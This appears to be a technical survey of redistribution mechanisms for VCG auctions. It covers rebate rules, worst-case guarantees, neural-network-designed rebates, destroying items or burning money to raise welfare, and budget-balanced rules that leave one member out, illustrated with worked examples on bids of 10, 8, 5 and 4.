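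If the second slot gets exactly one third as many clicks as the first, the mechanism is guaranteed to return 100 per cent of the payments. Each advertiser receives a third of the second-highest bid among the others. Suppose the first slot gets one click and the bids are 10, 8, 5 and 4. The two winners pay 7 and 1.67, and the rebates of 1.67, 1.67, 2.67 and 2.67 return the full 8.67. The totals match for any other bids too, because the alternating sum that ruled out exact balance for a single item is zero for this ratio of clicks.

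### Rebates based on revenue

When bidders' values for the items can differ freely, rebates can be calculated from auction revenues instead of bids. The revenue without a given bidder reflects which of the others compete for the same items. With unit demand, an additional bidder never lowers revenue, so Bailey's and Cavallo's calculations agree and the rule never runs a deficit. In the table, it returns 7 of the 12 paid. Gujar and Narahari showed that at most $2m$ bidders affect the payments for $m$ items, so the rule always returns at least $\frac{n-2m}{n}$ of the payments.

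They also proposed a rule called HETERO, which uses more of these revenues. It combines the revenue without the recipient, the average revenue if one more person were missing, the average with two more missing, and so on. They chose the weights so that HETERO matches the worst-case optimal rule when the items are identical. With five bidders and two items, for example, bidder $i$ receives

$$r_i=\tfrac{3}{11}\,T_{-i}-\tfrac{2}{11}\,\overline{T}_{-i},$$

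where $T_{-i}$ is the revenue without her and $\overline{T}_{-i}$ is its average after one more person leaves. With four bidders and two items, HETERO is just the Bailey–Cavallo rule.

Gujar and Narahari conjectured that HETERO never runs a deficit, keeps participation voluntary and guarantees that bidders get back the same share of the payments as under the best rule for identical units. No rule could guarantee more, since identical units are a special case.

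The evidence for HETERO came from simulations. It met all the conditions on 100,000 random sets of bids for each auction size tested. It also met them on every possible set of zeros and ones for two items and five to twelve bidders, almost 17 million sets in the case of twelve. But without the layers, success on zeros and ones doesn't extend to other bids. The Bailey–Cavallo rule returned more than HETERO about 70 per cent of the time, so a group that cares about typical results may prefer the simpler rule.

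### Gross substitutes

Guo (2011), in *VCG Redistribution with Gross Substitutes*, allowed people to want several different items, provided their preferences satisfy a condition called gross substitutes. Under this condition, a person who wants an item at given prices still wants it after the prices of other items rise. Someone who needs both a tent and a sleeping bag violates the condition, because she may give up on the tent when sleeping bags become expensive. The condition holds for unit demand, for identical units with nonincreasing marginal values, and for values that add up across items.

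Under this condition, a new member adds less value to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Guo derives from this that an additional bidder never lowers revenue and that a winner still wins something if another bidder leaves.

The second fact puts a lower bound on how much Cavallo's rule returns. If a winner left, the other winners would keep winning, and there would be at most $m$ winners in all. Only she and those winners can affect her payment, so at least $n-m-1$ other bidders could leave without changing it. Her full payment therefore counts towards at least that many rebates, each of which returns $1/n$ of it. This holds for every winner, so the rule returns at least $\frac{n-m-1}{n}$ of the payments. It can't guarantee more than this even when the units are identical. For ten bidders and two items, this raises the known guarantee from 60 to 70 per cent.

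In large groups, correcting the rebates leaves much less money unreturned. With 100 bidders and two items, at most four people affect the revenue. If each person received $\frac1{96}$ of the revenue the auction would raise without her, the 96 others would together receive all the money, and the rebates to these four would create a deficit. Guo therefore subtracts an estimate of the deficit from every rebate, again calculated without the recipient's own bid. The estimate is slightly wrong for at most six people. The corrected rule returns at least 99.73 per cent of the revenue, compared with 97 per cent under Cavallo's rule.

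More corrections of the same kind reduce the loss further, and a linear program finds suitable weights:

| Bidders | Items | Guarantee, Cavallo's rule | Guarantee, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 70% | 73.3333% |
| 50 | 2 | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 50 | 4 | 90% | 99.6028% |
| 100 | 4 | 95% | 99.9999% |

If 50 bidders paid a total of \$1 million for two items, Cavallo's rule could fail to return \$60,000 and the corrected rule about \$1. But the improvement is slight for small groups. With ten bidders and two items, the corrected rule guarantees the return of 73 per cent of the payments, while the best rule for identical units guarantees 92.8 per cent.

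### The best guarantee for unit demand

Guo (2012), in *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Heterogeneous-Item Auctions with Unit Demand*, closed that gap for people who want at most one item each, by proving Gujar and Narahari's conjecture. He kept the constants $c_j$ of the worst-case optimal rule for identical units and again replaced the ranked bids with numbers calculated from revenues, as in the extension to people who want several units. For a group $S$, let $R_0(S)$ be the VCG revenue when only its members bid, and let

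$$R_k(S)=\frac{1}{m+k}\Big[\sum_{a\in S}R_{k-1}(S-a)-(|S|-m-k)\,R_{k-1}(S)\Big],$$

where $S-a$ is the group without member $a$. A bidder's rebate is then

$$r=\frac1m\sum_{j=m+1}^{n-1}c_j\,R_{j-m-1}(\text{the other bidders}).$$

This is the same rule as HETERO, but the new form lets us reuse the proof for identical units. That proof works for any nonincreasing list of nonnegative numbers, so it is enough to show that $R_0\ge R_1\ge R_2\ge\dots\ge 0$.

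To show this, Guo treats the price of each item separately. The price of room A, for example, depends only on the people who would win if the group had a second copy of room A, and there are at most $m+1$ of them. For each item, the $k$-th number turns out to be the average of its price after $k$ people have left, each of whom was in this decisive group when they left. The price can't rise when people leave, and Guo uses this to show that the averages never increase with $k$. (The published paper only sketches that last step.)

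With unit demand, the bidders as a group are therefore guaranteed the same share of their payments back as with identical units, for instance 45 per cent for five bidders and two items. This holds even though differences between the items rule out linear rebates.

Guo conjectured that HETERO is also worst-case optimal under gross substitutes, but proved only that $R_0\ge R_1\ge 0$ in that setting. The conjecture still appears to be open. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (October 2026) lists worst-case optimal rules for multi-unit and heterogeneous-item auctions, but for gross substitutes it mentions only that the loss vanishes as the group grows.

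### When bidders want particular bundles

Without gross substitutes, an additional bidder can lower revenue, which is why, in the earlier example with items A and B, Bailey's rule ran a deficit and Cavallo's did not. Rastegari, Condon and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Revenue monotonicity in deterministic, dominant-strategy combinatorial auctions*, showed that such drops in revenue can occur in VCG and any other deterministic, strategy-proof auction that, roughly speaking, never turns away a loser who could win without hurting the winners.

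Even with unit demand, revenue can also fall when an existing bidder's value rises, as *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (2026) points out. In the table of rooms, raising bidder 1's value for room A from 8.50 to the listed 10 lowers bidder 3's payment from 4.50 to 4 and revenue from 12.50 to 12. This doesn't harm the rebates, because whatever bidder 1 reports, revenue never falls below the 4 that the auction would raise without her, and her rebate depends only on that 4.

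With bundles, a bidder can bring revenue below what the auction would raise without her. Guo and Conitzer (2008), in *Undominated VCG Redistribution Mechanisms*, give an example that shows how little money is then safe to return. Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for A and B together, bidder 2 offers 0.10 for A, and bidder 3 offers 9.80 for B. Bidder 1 wins both items and pays 9.90. The most that each of them could safely receive is as follows:

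- Bidder 1 can receive nothing, because if she bid zero, the other two would win without paying.
- Bidder 2 can receive at most 0.20, because if she bid 11, she and bidder 3 would win and pay only that much between them.
- Bidder 3 can receive at most 0.10, because if she bid zero, bidder 1 would pay only 0.10.

At most 0.30 of the 9.90 can go back.

As bidder 2's offer gets closer to zero and bidder 3's gets closer to 10, the share that can be returned approaches zero. Adding more bidders doesn't help, because someone who bids nothing in this example could also have brought the revenue down to almost zero by bidding 11 for A. No rule can therefore guarantee returning a positive share, however many bidders there are, and the same is true for identical units that are worth more in pairs. Guo and Conitzer concluded that the worst case was no longer a useful way to compare rules, and looked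 for undominated rules instead. An undominated rule that ever returns anything must return the whole payment for at least some bids.

### Learning the rebates with neural networks

A group can't tell from the worst-case results which rule returns the most on average when the items differ. In *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks*, Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar (2018) trained networks on random bids to look for such rules. They also tested whether networks could reproduce the known worst-case guarantees.

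Their networks calculate each person's rebate only from the other people's bids, so truthful bidding remains best, and they use the same weights for everyone. The linear version is a weighted sum. The nonlinear version adds a hidden layer of up to 1,000 units that output zero instead of a negative number, so the rebate can have kinks, as the revenue does. Training rewards larger rebates and heavily penalises deficits. When the aim is to improve the worst case, it also penalises negative rebates and any set of bids for which the returned share is below the target. Training used between 10,000 and 100,000 sets of bids and took from a few minutes to a day.

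For differing items, they report these shares of the payments:

| Bidders | Items | Best possible guarantee | Linear network, worst case | Nonlinear network, worst case | Nonlinear network trained for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.454 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.930 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.615 | 0 | 0.614 | 0.954 |

The zeros agree with Gujar and Narahari's impossibility result, and the nonlinear networks come close to HETERO's guarantee without using its formula. The average-case results were new, because nobody had found the rule that performs best on average when items differ.

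These figures describe performance on samples, however, and a penalty discourages deficits but doesn't rule them out. For ten bidders and two identical units, the linear network's reported worst case is 0.936, although no rule can guarantee more than 0.928. Either the network sometimes breaks one of the conditions or the samples missed its worst case.

*Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), which applies the method to shared projects, calls this the first and only attempt to design redistribution rules with neural networks, but there had already been at least one other, for auctions. *A Neural Architecture for Designing Truthful and Efficient Auctions* (2019), by Tacchetti, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a network that also handles bundles. The network receives the other people's bids and the results of smaller imaginary auctions among those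 people, which show who would win if only the most valuable bundle were for sale, then the top two, and so on. It processes each person separately and adds up the results, so the same network works for groups of different sizes. After training on groups of nine and eleven, it also worked for groups of ten.

Tacchetti and colleagues tested their network on identical units, on different items with unit demand, and on bundles that were sometimes worth about 10 per cent more than their parts. One version learned the whole Groves charge and cut payments by at least 60 per cent compared with VCG, with no deficits in 2,000 test auctions. Another learned only the rebates and returned more money to the bidders, but ran an occasional deficit. Ordinary networks trained on the same data sometimes ran deficits of up to half the VCG payments. When Tacchetti and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 network, it ran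 deficits significantly more often than their own.

So a network can return most of the money on average even for bundles, where no positive guarantee is possible. But neither group of researchers can promise that the members will never have to put in extra money. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* does rule out deficits with its correction, but tests it only on identical units. The correction doesn't require identical units, but with differing items the program would have to search over every possible list of values a bidder might report, instead of every possible single value, and that search grows quickly with the number of items.

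## Can it pay to waste an item or pass over the highest bidder?

Every rule so far gives the items to the people who value them most. If the four members with values 10, 8, 5 and 4 share three identical parking spaces this way, the winners pay 4 each. A voluntary rule can't return any of that 12, so the members keep only 11 of the 23 that the spaces are worth. If they closed one space before the auction, the top two would pay 5 each, the worst-case optimal rule would return 8.50 of that 10, and the members would end up with 16.50.

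With two spaces, unlike with three, no single member can bring the price down to zero, so the group can safely return some of the revenue. By closing a space, the group loses 5 in value but keeps 10.50 in payments it would otherwise lose. In *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, Drexl and Kleiner (2015) conclude that if inefficient rules can leave people with more, it is not clear why a group should insist on efficiency.

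Wasting units can also raise the welfare a group is guaranteed in the worst case. When ten people share nine units, no efficient, voluntary rule without a deficit guarantees them any share of first-best welfare. If the group destroys five units and allocates the other four by the worst-case optimal rule, it keeps at least about 30 per cent. This is because the four highest values always make up at least four-ninths of the total of the nine highest, and the rule preserves at least $1-\frac{126}{382}$, or 67 per cent, of what the four units are worth.

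### Destroying units

One improvement on this, from Guo and Conitzer's *Better redistribution with inefficient allocation in multi-unit auctions with unit demand* (2008), is to take all nine units into account when choosing the rebates. If only five of the ten people want a unit, at 10 each, first-best welfare is 50, and if all ten do, it is 90. The worst-case optimal rule for four units guarantees the same 26.80 in both cases. A rule designed to guarantee a fixed share of first-best welfare can return less in the first case and more in the second, which raises the guarantee from 30 to 44 per cent. Four units can't guarantee more than that, because they are worth only four-ninths as much as nine when all values are equal.

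Destroying a unit only some of the time works far better. With $m$ units and $n$ bidders, the group destroys one unit with probability $\frac{n-m}{n-1}$ and runs the VCG auction for the rest. Whatever the outcome of the draw, each person receives $\frac{m-1}{n-1}$ of the $m$-th highest bid among the others. For the $m$ highest bidders that bid is $b_{m+1}$, and for the remaining $n-m$ it is $b_m$, so the rebates add up to

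$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}\big[\,m\,b_{m+1}+(n-m)\,b_m\,\big].$$

The auction collects $m\,b_{m+1}$ if all the units survive and $(m-1)\,b_m$ if one is destroyed. The average of these amounts, weighted by their probabilities, equals the total rebates, so on average all the money goes back to the bidders. The only loss is the destroyed unit, which would have gone to the winner with the lowest value. That value is at most $1/m$ of first-best welfare, so the expected loss is at most $\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$ of first-best welfare. With ten people and nine units, the bound is $\frac1{81}$, so the group keeps at least about 98.8 per cent of first-best welfare on average.

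With the three parking spaces, the group would close one with probability one third. The members would end up with 21.33 on average, compared with 11 under the efficient rule.

The budget balances only on average, though. The rebates total 11.33, while the auction collects 12 if all three spaces stay open and 10 if one closes. Guo points out that charging everybody their expected payment instead would remove the deficit but weaken the incentives, because truthful bidding would then be best only on average over the draw. The member with value 5 would pay 2.67 and get 2.67 back whether or not she got a space. If her space closed, she would wish she had bid zero and kept the rebate.

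Guo and Conitzer also divide the bidders at random into two groups, allot some units to each group and run a separate VCG auction in each. Each group's payments go to the other group, so nobody's bid affects the money their own group receives. In the smallest version, with a single item, one bidder drawn at random sits out and receives the price the winner pays. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the item goes to the bidder who bid 8 if the highest bidder is the one sitting out, and to the highest bidder otherwise. The bidders' total gain averages 9.50, compared with 8.50 under the Bailey–Cavallo rule.

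The share of first-best welfare that each approach guarantees depends on the number of units:

| Bidders | Units | Efficient rule | Fixed number destroyed | Random number destroyed | Two groups | Mixture of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 26.7% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 96.2% |
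| 8 | 3 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 76.2% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 5 | 27.6% | 45.2% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| 8 | 7 | 0% | 42.2% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The guarantees in the last three columns hold only on average over the random draw. If the smallest version of the two-group rule excludes the only person who wants the item, the group gets nothing.

Guo proves that a linear program finds the best mixture of any given list of such rules, together with its rebates. As with identical units, the program only has to check bids of 0 and 1. He also proves the 98.8 per cent guarantee and its general formula. For the two-group rules, he proves that the worst case occurs when there are exactly as many interested people as units and those people all have the same value, and that mixing different divisions doesn't help.

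He only conjectures that the best random rule either destroys nothing or destroys one unit with the probability above. He also conjectures that the best division always separates one person with no unit, one person with one unit, or two people with one unit between them. He checked both conjectures for up to ten bidders. Even if they are true, they don't cover other kinds of strategy-proof rules.

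### Letting the bids decide

Guo and Conitzer's rules set the number of units to destroy without using the bids. In *Destroy to Save*, de Clippel, Naroditskiy and colleagues (2012) make that number depend on the bids and avoid random draws. Their example is six roommates who own a five-seat car and all want to go to the countryside.

Under any strategy-proof rule for people who want one item each, a bidder faces a threshold that depends only on the others' bids. If her bid is above the threshold, she gets an item and pays the threshold. Whether or not she wins, she receives a rebate that also depends only on the others' bids. An efficient rule must set the threshold at the $m$-th highest of the other bids. An inefficient rule can set it higher, and an item goes unused if too few people reach their thresholds.

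Searching over all possible thresholds is too hard, so de Clippel and colleagues considered only thresholds equal to the larger of the $m$-th highest of the other bids and a fraction $k$ of some higher one. For a fixed threshold, finding the best rebates that are linear within certain regions of bids is a linear program. They tried 40 values of $k$ for each choice of the higher bid. The best rules they found never destroyed more than one item. For ten bidders and at most four items, they found nothing better than the efficient worst-case optimal rule.

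The computed rules suggested a simpler one, which they call SimpleDestroy. If the other bids in descending order are $x_1, x_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{threshold}=\max\Big\{\tfrac{n-m}{n}\,x_{m-1},\;x_m\Big\},\qquad \text{rebate}=\text{threshold}-\tfrac{n-m}{n}\,x_{m-1}.$$

For the four members and three parking spaces, the fraction is one quarter:

| Bid | Other bids | Threshold | Gets a space | Rebate | Utility |
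|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 5, 4 | 4 | yes | 2.75 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 10, 5, 4 | 4 | yes | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 4 | 4 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 5 | 5 | no | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **10.50** | **21.50** |

The same three people get the spaces at the same price as under the efficient rule, but now 10.50 of the 12 goes back to the bidders. SimpleDestroy doesn't close a space on these bids, but it can return money because it would close one on some other sets of bids. If the bidder with value 5 bid zero, the ordinary price would fall to zero, but under SimpleDestroy the three winners would still pay 1, 1 and 2, because nobody gets a space for less than a quarter of the second-highest of the other bids. Those payments would be enough to cover her rebate of 2.

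SimpleDestroy guarantees at least

$$1-\frac{(n-m)(n-m+1)}{n(n-1)}$$

of first-best welfare. With one fewer item than bidders, this equals $1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}$, which is 93 per cent for the roommates and 97.8 per cent for ten people and nine units. Unlike the figures for random destruction, these hold for every set of bids and whatever people's attitude to risk. With only one item the formula gives zero, so a group sharing a single item should use the efficient rule.

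A large group can choose between SimpleDestroy and the best efficient rule based on the number of items per person. With items for three-quarters of the members, SimpleDestroy guarantees about 94 per cent and the efficient rule only 33 per cent. Below about 0.555 items per person, the efficient rule guarantees more. As the group grows, the better of the two guarantees at least 80 per cent in the limit, at any ratio of items to people.

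SimpleDestroy isn't the best possible rule. For three people and two items, it guarantees 67 per cent, while a more complicated threshold guarantees 75 per cent, which Naroditskiy proved to be the maximum without random draws. De Clippel and colleagues left open what the best rule is for larger groups and whether destroying more than one item ever helps.

### When no money can go back

In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) study a harsher setting in which the group can't return any payment. They have in mind computer networks, where users' payments take the form of delays or pointless computing problems. The objective is still the members' total value minus their payments.

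If two people want one item, a second-price auction leaves them, in total, with the difference between their values, and a free lottery leaves them with the average. The lottery is better unless one value is more than three times the other. The lottery also does better than the auction on bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, but the Bailey–Cavallo rule does better than both. Whether the highest bidder should get the item therefore depends on whether the payment can be returned to the bidders.

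Hartline and Roughgarden work out the best rule when values are independent draws from a known distribution, with density $f$ and with $F(v)$ the probability of a value below $v$. In a truthful rule, a person's expected utility at value $v$ is the sum of her chances of winning at every lower value. Improving the chances of someone with value $v$ therefore benefits everyone with a higher value too. Averaged over the distribution, giving the item to a person with value $v$ adds

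$$\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

to the members' total. For uniform values between 0 and 1 this equals $1-v$, so the group would gain most by favouring people with low values. Truthfulness rules that out, because a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning. The best the group can do is treat everyone the same, which means a lottery. The same holds whenever the expression never rises with $v$. If it never falls, as with some distributions that have many extreme values, the second-price auction is optimal. In mixed cases the best rule is an auction that treats certain ranges of bids as ties and breaks them at random.

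With four bidders and uniform values, the lottery leaves 0.50 on average and the second-price auction 0.20, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule leaves 0.70.

The difference grows with the size of the group. Hartline and Roughgarden prove that, without rebates, the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+\log\frac nm)$. Their proof that no rule can do better uses exponentially distributed values, for which the lottery is optimal. With an average value of 1 and a hundred people competing for one item, the lottery leaves the group with 1 on average, while the highest value averages 5.19. The Bailey–Cavallo rule would lose only 0.01 of that. The cost of burnt payments is therefore large for a group that could use rebates, although Hartline and Roughgarden call it "relatively modest".

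Public services often ration in this way, for example by making patients wait or applicants fill in long forms. Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility*, extend the analysis to cases where the items differ and each person wants only one. Each person picks a favourite from a list that shows either a price for each item or the chance of getting it free. If several people pick the same item, a draw decides who gets it. If all values are independent, the better of these two kinds of list gives people at least about 18 per cent of what the best possible rule would, and at least 31 per cent if the values also come from the same distribution.

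Destroying payments can help even a buyer and seller who could have kept the money between them. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies one seller and one buyer, each with a private value. If the seller receives everything the buyer pays, a strategy-proof, voluntary rule can only set a price in advance, possibly at random. A price of 5 allows a trade between a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 6, but not between a seller with value 9 and a buyer with value 14.

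A rule without random draws can't allow both trades, even if it may destroy money. If a buyer with value 14 met the seller with value 1, the buyer would pay at most 6, because a buyer with value 6 also gets the item from that seller. The seller would have to receive at least 9, because a seller with value 9 also sells to that buyer, so the rule would run a deficit. But if trades happen only with some probability, a rule that destroys money at some values can avoid a deficit at others. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the traders' gains can then be any number of times larger than under the best rule that destroys nothing. Still, no rule that destroys money in this way guarantees a fixed share of the gains from efficient trade.

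### Could a group keep its word?

All these rules assume that the group destroys what it says it will, but once the bids are in, everyone would rather use the empty seat or parking space. Suppose four bidders value a parking space at 10, 8, 3 and 1, and there are three spaces. Under SimpleDestroy, the bidder with value 3 faces a threshold of 2, so she gains 1 by bidding truthfully. If she bids 1.90 instead, the third space stays closed. But if she expects the group to give her the closed space for free, she expects to gain 3 by lying. The rule is strategy-proof only if the members believe that the space will stay closed.

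Guo and Conitzer's rules are easier to carry out in this respect because the number of units they destroy doesn't depend on the bids, so the group can make the draw and get rid of the unit before anyone bids. With SimpleDestroy, the group has to wait for the bids, but it destroys an item only when the person who would have received it values it fairly little. The roommates would leave the fifth seat empty only if the fifth-highest value were less than a sixth of the fourth-highest. They would lose little by keeping their word, although the person left at home might still object.

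I think the most practical solution is to promise the spare item to an outsider, who would object if the group took it back. Moulin gives leftover money to such a person, whom he calls a residual claimant. This also works for items, as long as the outsider doesn't pay the members or share the benefit with them. Time spent on waiting and paperwork doesn't raise this problem, because it can't be recovered.

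## What must be given up to balance the budget exactly?

Even a small surplus can do harm if whoever receives it also controls how much there is to share. *Budget Balance in Social Choice* (Faltings, 2006) gives the example of an airport with two take-off slots and four airlines that value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. In an auction, the two winners each pay the airport 3, for a total of 6. If the airport closes a runway and sells only one slot, the winner pays 8, so the airport earns more by offering a worse service.

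No efficient, strategy-proof rule can return all the money for every set of bids. A group that wants exact balance can give up efficiency, so that the item sometimes goes to someone who doesn't value it most. Or it can keep efficiency and accept a weaker incentive to bid truthfully, one that depends on what the bidders believe about each other or about the payment rule.

### Leaving one person out

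Faltings's own solution is the draw that Guo and Conitzer later used as the smallest version of their two-group rule, in which one member sits out and receives the proceeds. In *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice* (2005), he had already proposed this for group decisions in general. On randomly generated problems it left people significantly better off than VCG without rebates. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the average total of 9.50 comes from four equally likely cases:

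| Left out | Winner | Price, paid to the person left out | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| **Average** | | **6.50** | **9.50** |

The person left out cannot gain by lying because her bid is not used. The others are in an ordinary second-price auction, and it makes no difference to them who receives the payment. The draw does not depend on the bids, so truthful bidding is best whoever is left out.

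The group loses something only when it leaves out the highest bidder, so the average loss is $(b_1-b_2)/n$. The Bailey–Cavallo rule loses $2(b_2-b_3)/n$. If the top bid were 1,000 instead of 10, leaving someone out would lose 248 on average, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule would still lose only 1.50. When values are uniformly distributed, leaving someone out loses half as much on average as the Bailey–Cavallo rule. Both methods leave the four airlines 15 on average, compared with 12 if the airport keeps the revenue.

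The draw also removes the competence penalty on average. The runner-up has a one-quarter chance of being left out and receiving 5, and a one-quarter chance of gaining 3 because the highest bidder is left out, so she averages 2. The two lowest bidders each have a one-quarter chance of receiving 8, so they also average 2. In general, every bidder except the highest averages exactly $1/n$ of the second-highest value, and the highest bidder averages at least that much. No efficient, strategy-proof rule without a deficit can guarantee this.

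In 2011, Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues, in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, proved that the average loss is never more than $1/n$ of first-best welfare, as long as nobody places a negative value on any outcome. Let $V$ be first-best welfare and $v_i(o^*)$ member $i$'s part of it. If the group leaves out member $i$, the others choose what is best for them, so their total is at least the $V-v_i(o^*)$ they would have had from the efficient decision. Member $i$ gets at least zero from their choice. Averaging over the draw gives

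$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(V-v_i(o^*)\big)=V-\frac{V}{n}.$$

This is a weak guarantee for a single item. With ten bidders, it allows a loss of 10 per cent, whereas the worst-case optimal rule never loses more than 1.8 per cent. But the proof doesn't depend on assumptions about items or unit demand, so it also covers bundles and members who care who else wins. In those settings, efficient rules with voluntary participation can't guarantee to return any of the payments.

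### Sharing out the proceeds

In an auction with a high price, the others will envy the person left out. Guo and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which everyone pays and receives what she would on average over the draw. Each member pays her average VCG charge, minus $1/n$ of what the auction would raise without her. In the example, the highest bidder pays 5.25 and gets back 1.25, the runner-up pays 1.25 and gets it all back, and the other two receive 2 each. The rebates are the same as under the Bailey–Cavallo rule, but here their total exactly matches the total payments. Faltings had already described this version in an unpublished paper and a patent.

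Truthful bidding is then best only on average over the draw. Suppose the draw leaves out the person with value 4, so the item goes to the highest bidder. The runner-up gets nothing, but she would have received 1.25 if she had bid zero. Similarly, no one loses on average by taking part, but a particular draw may leave someone worse off than if they had stayed out.

With several units, the group can give the chosen member a unit for free and auction the others. Moulin, who credits the idea to Jason Hartline, shows that with $m$ units this loses at most $1/m$ of first-best welfare. Suppose members with values 10, 8, 5 and 4 share three parking spaces. If the member with value 4 gets the free space, the top two pay her 5 each and the total value is 22 out of a possible 23. If anyone else gets it, nothing is lost, because that member would have had a space anyway. Even 22 is more than the 21.50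 that the group keeps under SimpleDestroy, which sometimes closes a space.

The worst case loses a third of first-best welfare, and it occurs when the chosen member has no use for a space and the others all value one equally. Drawing the member at random lowers the worst-case average loss to a twelfth. In large groups the loss is small even without a draw. A hundred people sharing fifty units lose at most 2 per cent, while the best efficient rule can lose about 8 per cent, even if it is allowed to charge people so much that they would rather have stayed out.

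Guo and colleagues also improve on the simple draw for one kind of decision. Suppose four members have 100 that they can either spend on a bridge or divide equally. They ignore one member at random and build the bridge if the other three members' values add up to at least a set threshold. Faltings's rule sets it at 75, those three members' share of the money. Any threshold from 66.67 to 100 guarantees 75 per cent of the best possible total on average, counting the 100 as part of the total if they keep it. The draw does worst when only one member wants the bridge but values it very highly, because she has a one-quarter chance of being ignored.

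The improved rule protects against this by building the bridge one time in five without asking anyone, and otherwise using a threshold of 100. The guarantee rises to 80 per cent, or $\frac{n}{n+1}$ in general, and no other mixture of thresholds does better. The drawback is that the group sometimes builds a bridge that nobody wants. If we counted only the gain over keeping the money, the rule would guarantee nothing. Guo and colleagues leave open whether some other random rule can lower the general bound of $1/n$.

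### Why someone has to be ignored

Nath and Sandholm prove in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* that, for a large class of decisions, a strategy-proof, exactly balanced and neutral rule must permanently ignore someone in the group. The result applies to rules that don't use random draws, and "neutral" means that the rule doesn't favour any option in advance. Their example is a group of friends choosing a film, where each friend may place any value within a certain range on each film.

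Earlier results imply that such a rule chooses the film with the highest weighted sum of values, with a fixed weight for each friend. If all the weights are positive, the budget cannot balance exactly, for much the same reason as in the efficient case, where the weights are equal. At least one friend must therefore have a weight of zero. Nath and Sandholm call this friend a sink because the others' payments flow to her.

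The best such rule ignores one friend and weights the rest equally. Suppose values lie between −5 and 5. The ignored friend may prefer one film by almost 10 while the others together barely prefer another, so the group can lose almost 10. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the group, so the largest loss per person falls in proportion to $1/n$. If values are unrestricted, a deterministic, strategy-proof and neutral rule that lets some money leave the group can't make the loss per person fall any faster, counting both the money that leaves and the loss from choosing a worse film.

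If there are only two films, drawing the sink at random roughly halves the worst average loss. Suppose three of five friends prefer the first film by 10 and two prefer the second by 10. Leaving out one of the three produces a tie, which a slight change in the values could tip to the second film. The group then loses about 10 whenever one of the three is drawn as the sink, which happens with probability three-fifths. If there are more films than friends, no rule that chooses a single sink for each set of reports and follows the others' best choice improves on the deterministic worst case.

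A rule that gives the money to an irrelevant person, someone whose opinion could not have changed the result, can be manipulated. A friend can misreport so that nobody is irrelevant, which forces a random draw and gives her a chance of receiving the money. Nath and Sandholm repair the rule by first drawing a default sink and then looking for an irrelevant person among the others. This is strategy-proof, but it chooses the same film as leaving out the default sink would, so the loss is no smaller.

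Rules that don't rely on a sink might do better. For two people and two options, every strategy-proof rule that picks a sink at random can lose at least half the range of values on average. A computer search over all random rules found that the unavoidable loss is more than a fifth of the range, but probably well under half. The search allowed only a limited number of possible values, so it gives a lower limit on the loss but not a usable rule. The best random rule is still unknown, even in this small case.

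Nath and Sandholm also tested the random sink on film ratings from MovieLens and joke ratings from Jester, with groups of 10 to 210 people. The average loss was about a fifth of the two-option worst case for groups of 10, and close to a hundredth for groups of 210. This is encouraging for large groups, which rarely split so evenly that one person changes the outcome. But star ratings don't measure value in money, and most people had not rated most films. Nath and Sandholm filled the gaps by drawing at random from other people's ratings of the same film, so the simulated groups may lack the shared tastes that divide real ones.

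### A fixed price for two bidders

The theorem about sinks doesn't cover an ordinary auction, where each person is known to get no value if somebody else wins. Two people can then balance the budget without ignoring either of them. Under a posted price, one person owns the item by default and sells it to the other at a price fixed in advance if both agree. Under an option rule, the second person can buy at the fixed price whether or not the owner agrees. Both rules are strategy-proof because nobody's report affects the price.

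Two bidders are the hardest case for rebates, since none of the second-price auction's revenue can be returned to them. Drexl and Kleiner show that balanced rules are often the best available in this case. They compare all deterministic, strategy-proof, voluntary rules that always allocate the item and never run a deficit, for values drawn independently from known distributions. If the hazard rate $f(v)/(1-F(v))$ never falls as $v$ rises, either a posted price or an option gives the two bidders the highest average combined payoff after payments.

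For uniform values between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.50, which leaves the two bidders with 0.625 of a possible 0.667 on average. The second-price auction leaves them with only 0.333, and always giving the item to the same person leaves 0.50. Drexl and Kleiner prove that, under the same condition on the hazard rate, giving the item to whoever has the higher expected value beats every efficient rule. With two bidders, Faltings's draw is equivalent to a coin toss, because the remaining bidder gets the item for free.

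The proof starts from a rule in which the price one person faces rises in steps with the other's bid. Raising a step stops some worthwhile transfers and changes how much money is lost. When the hazard rate never falls, moving a step to one end of its range is at least as good as leaving it in the middle. Repeating this removes the steps until a single price remains.

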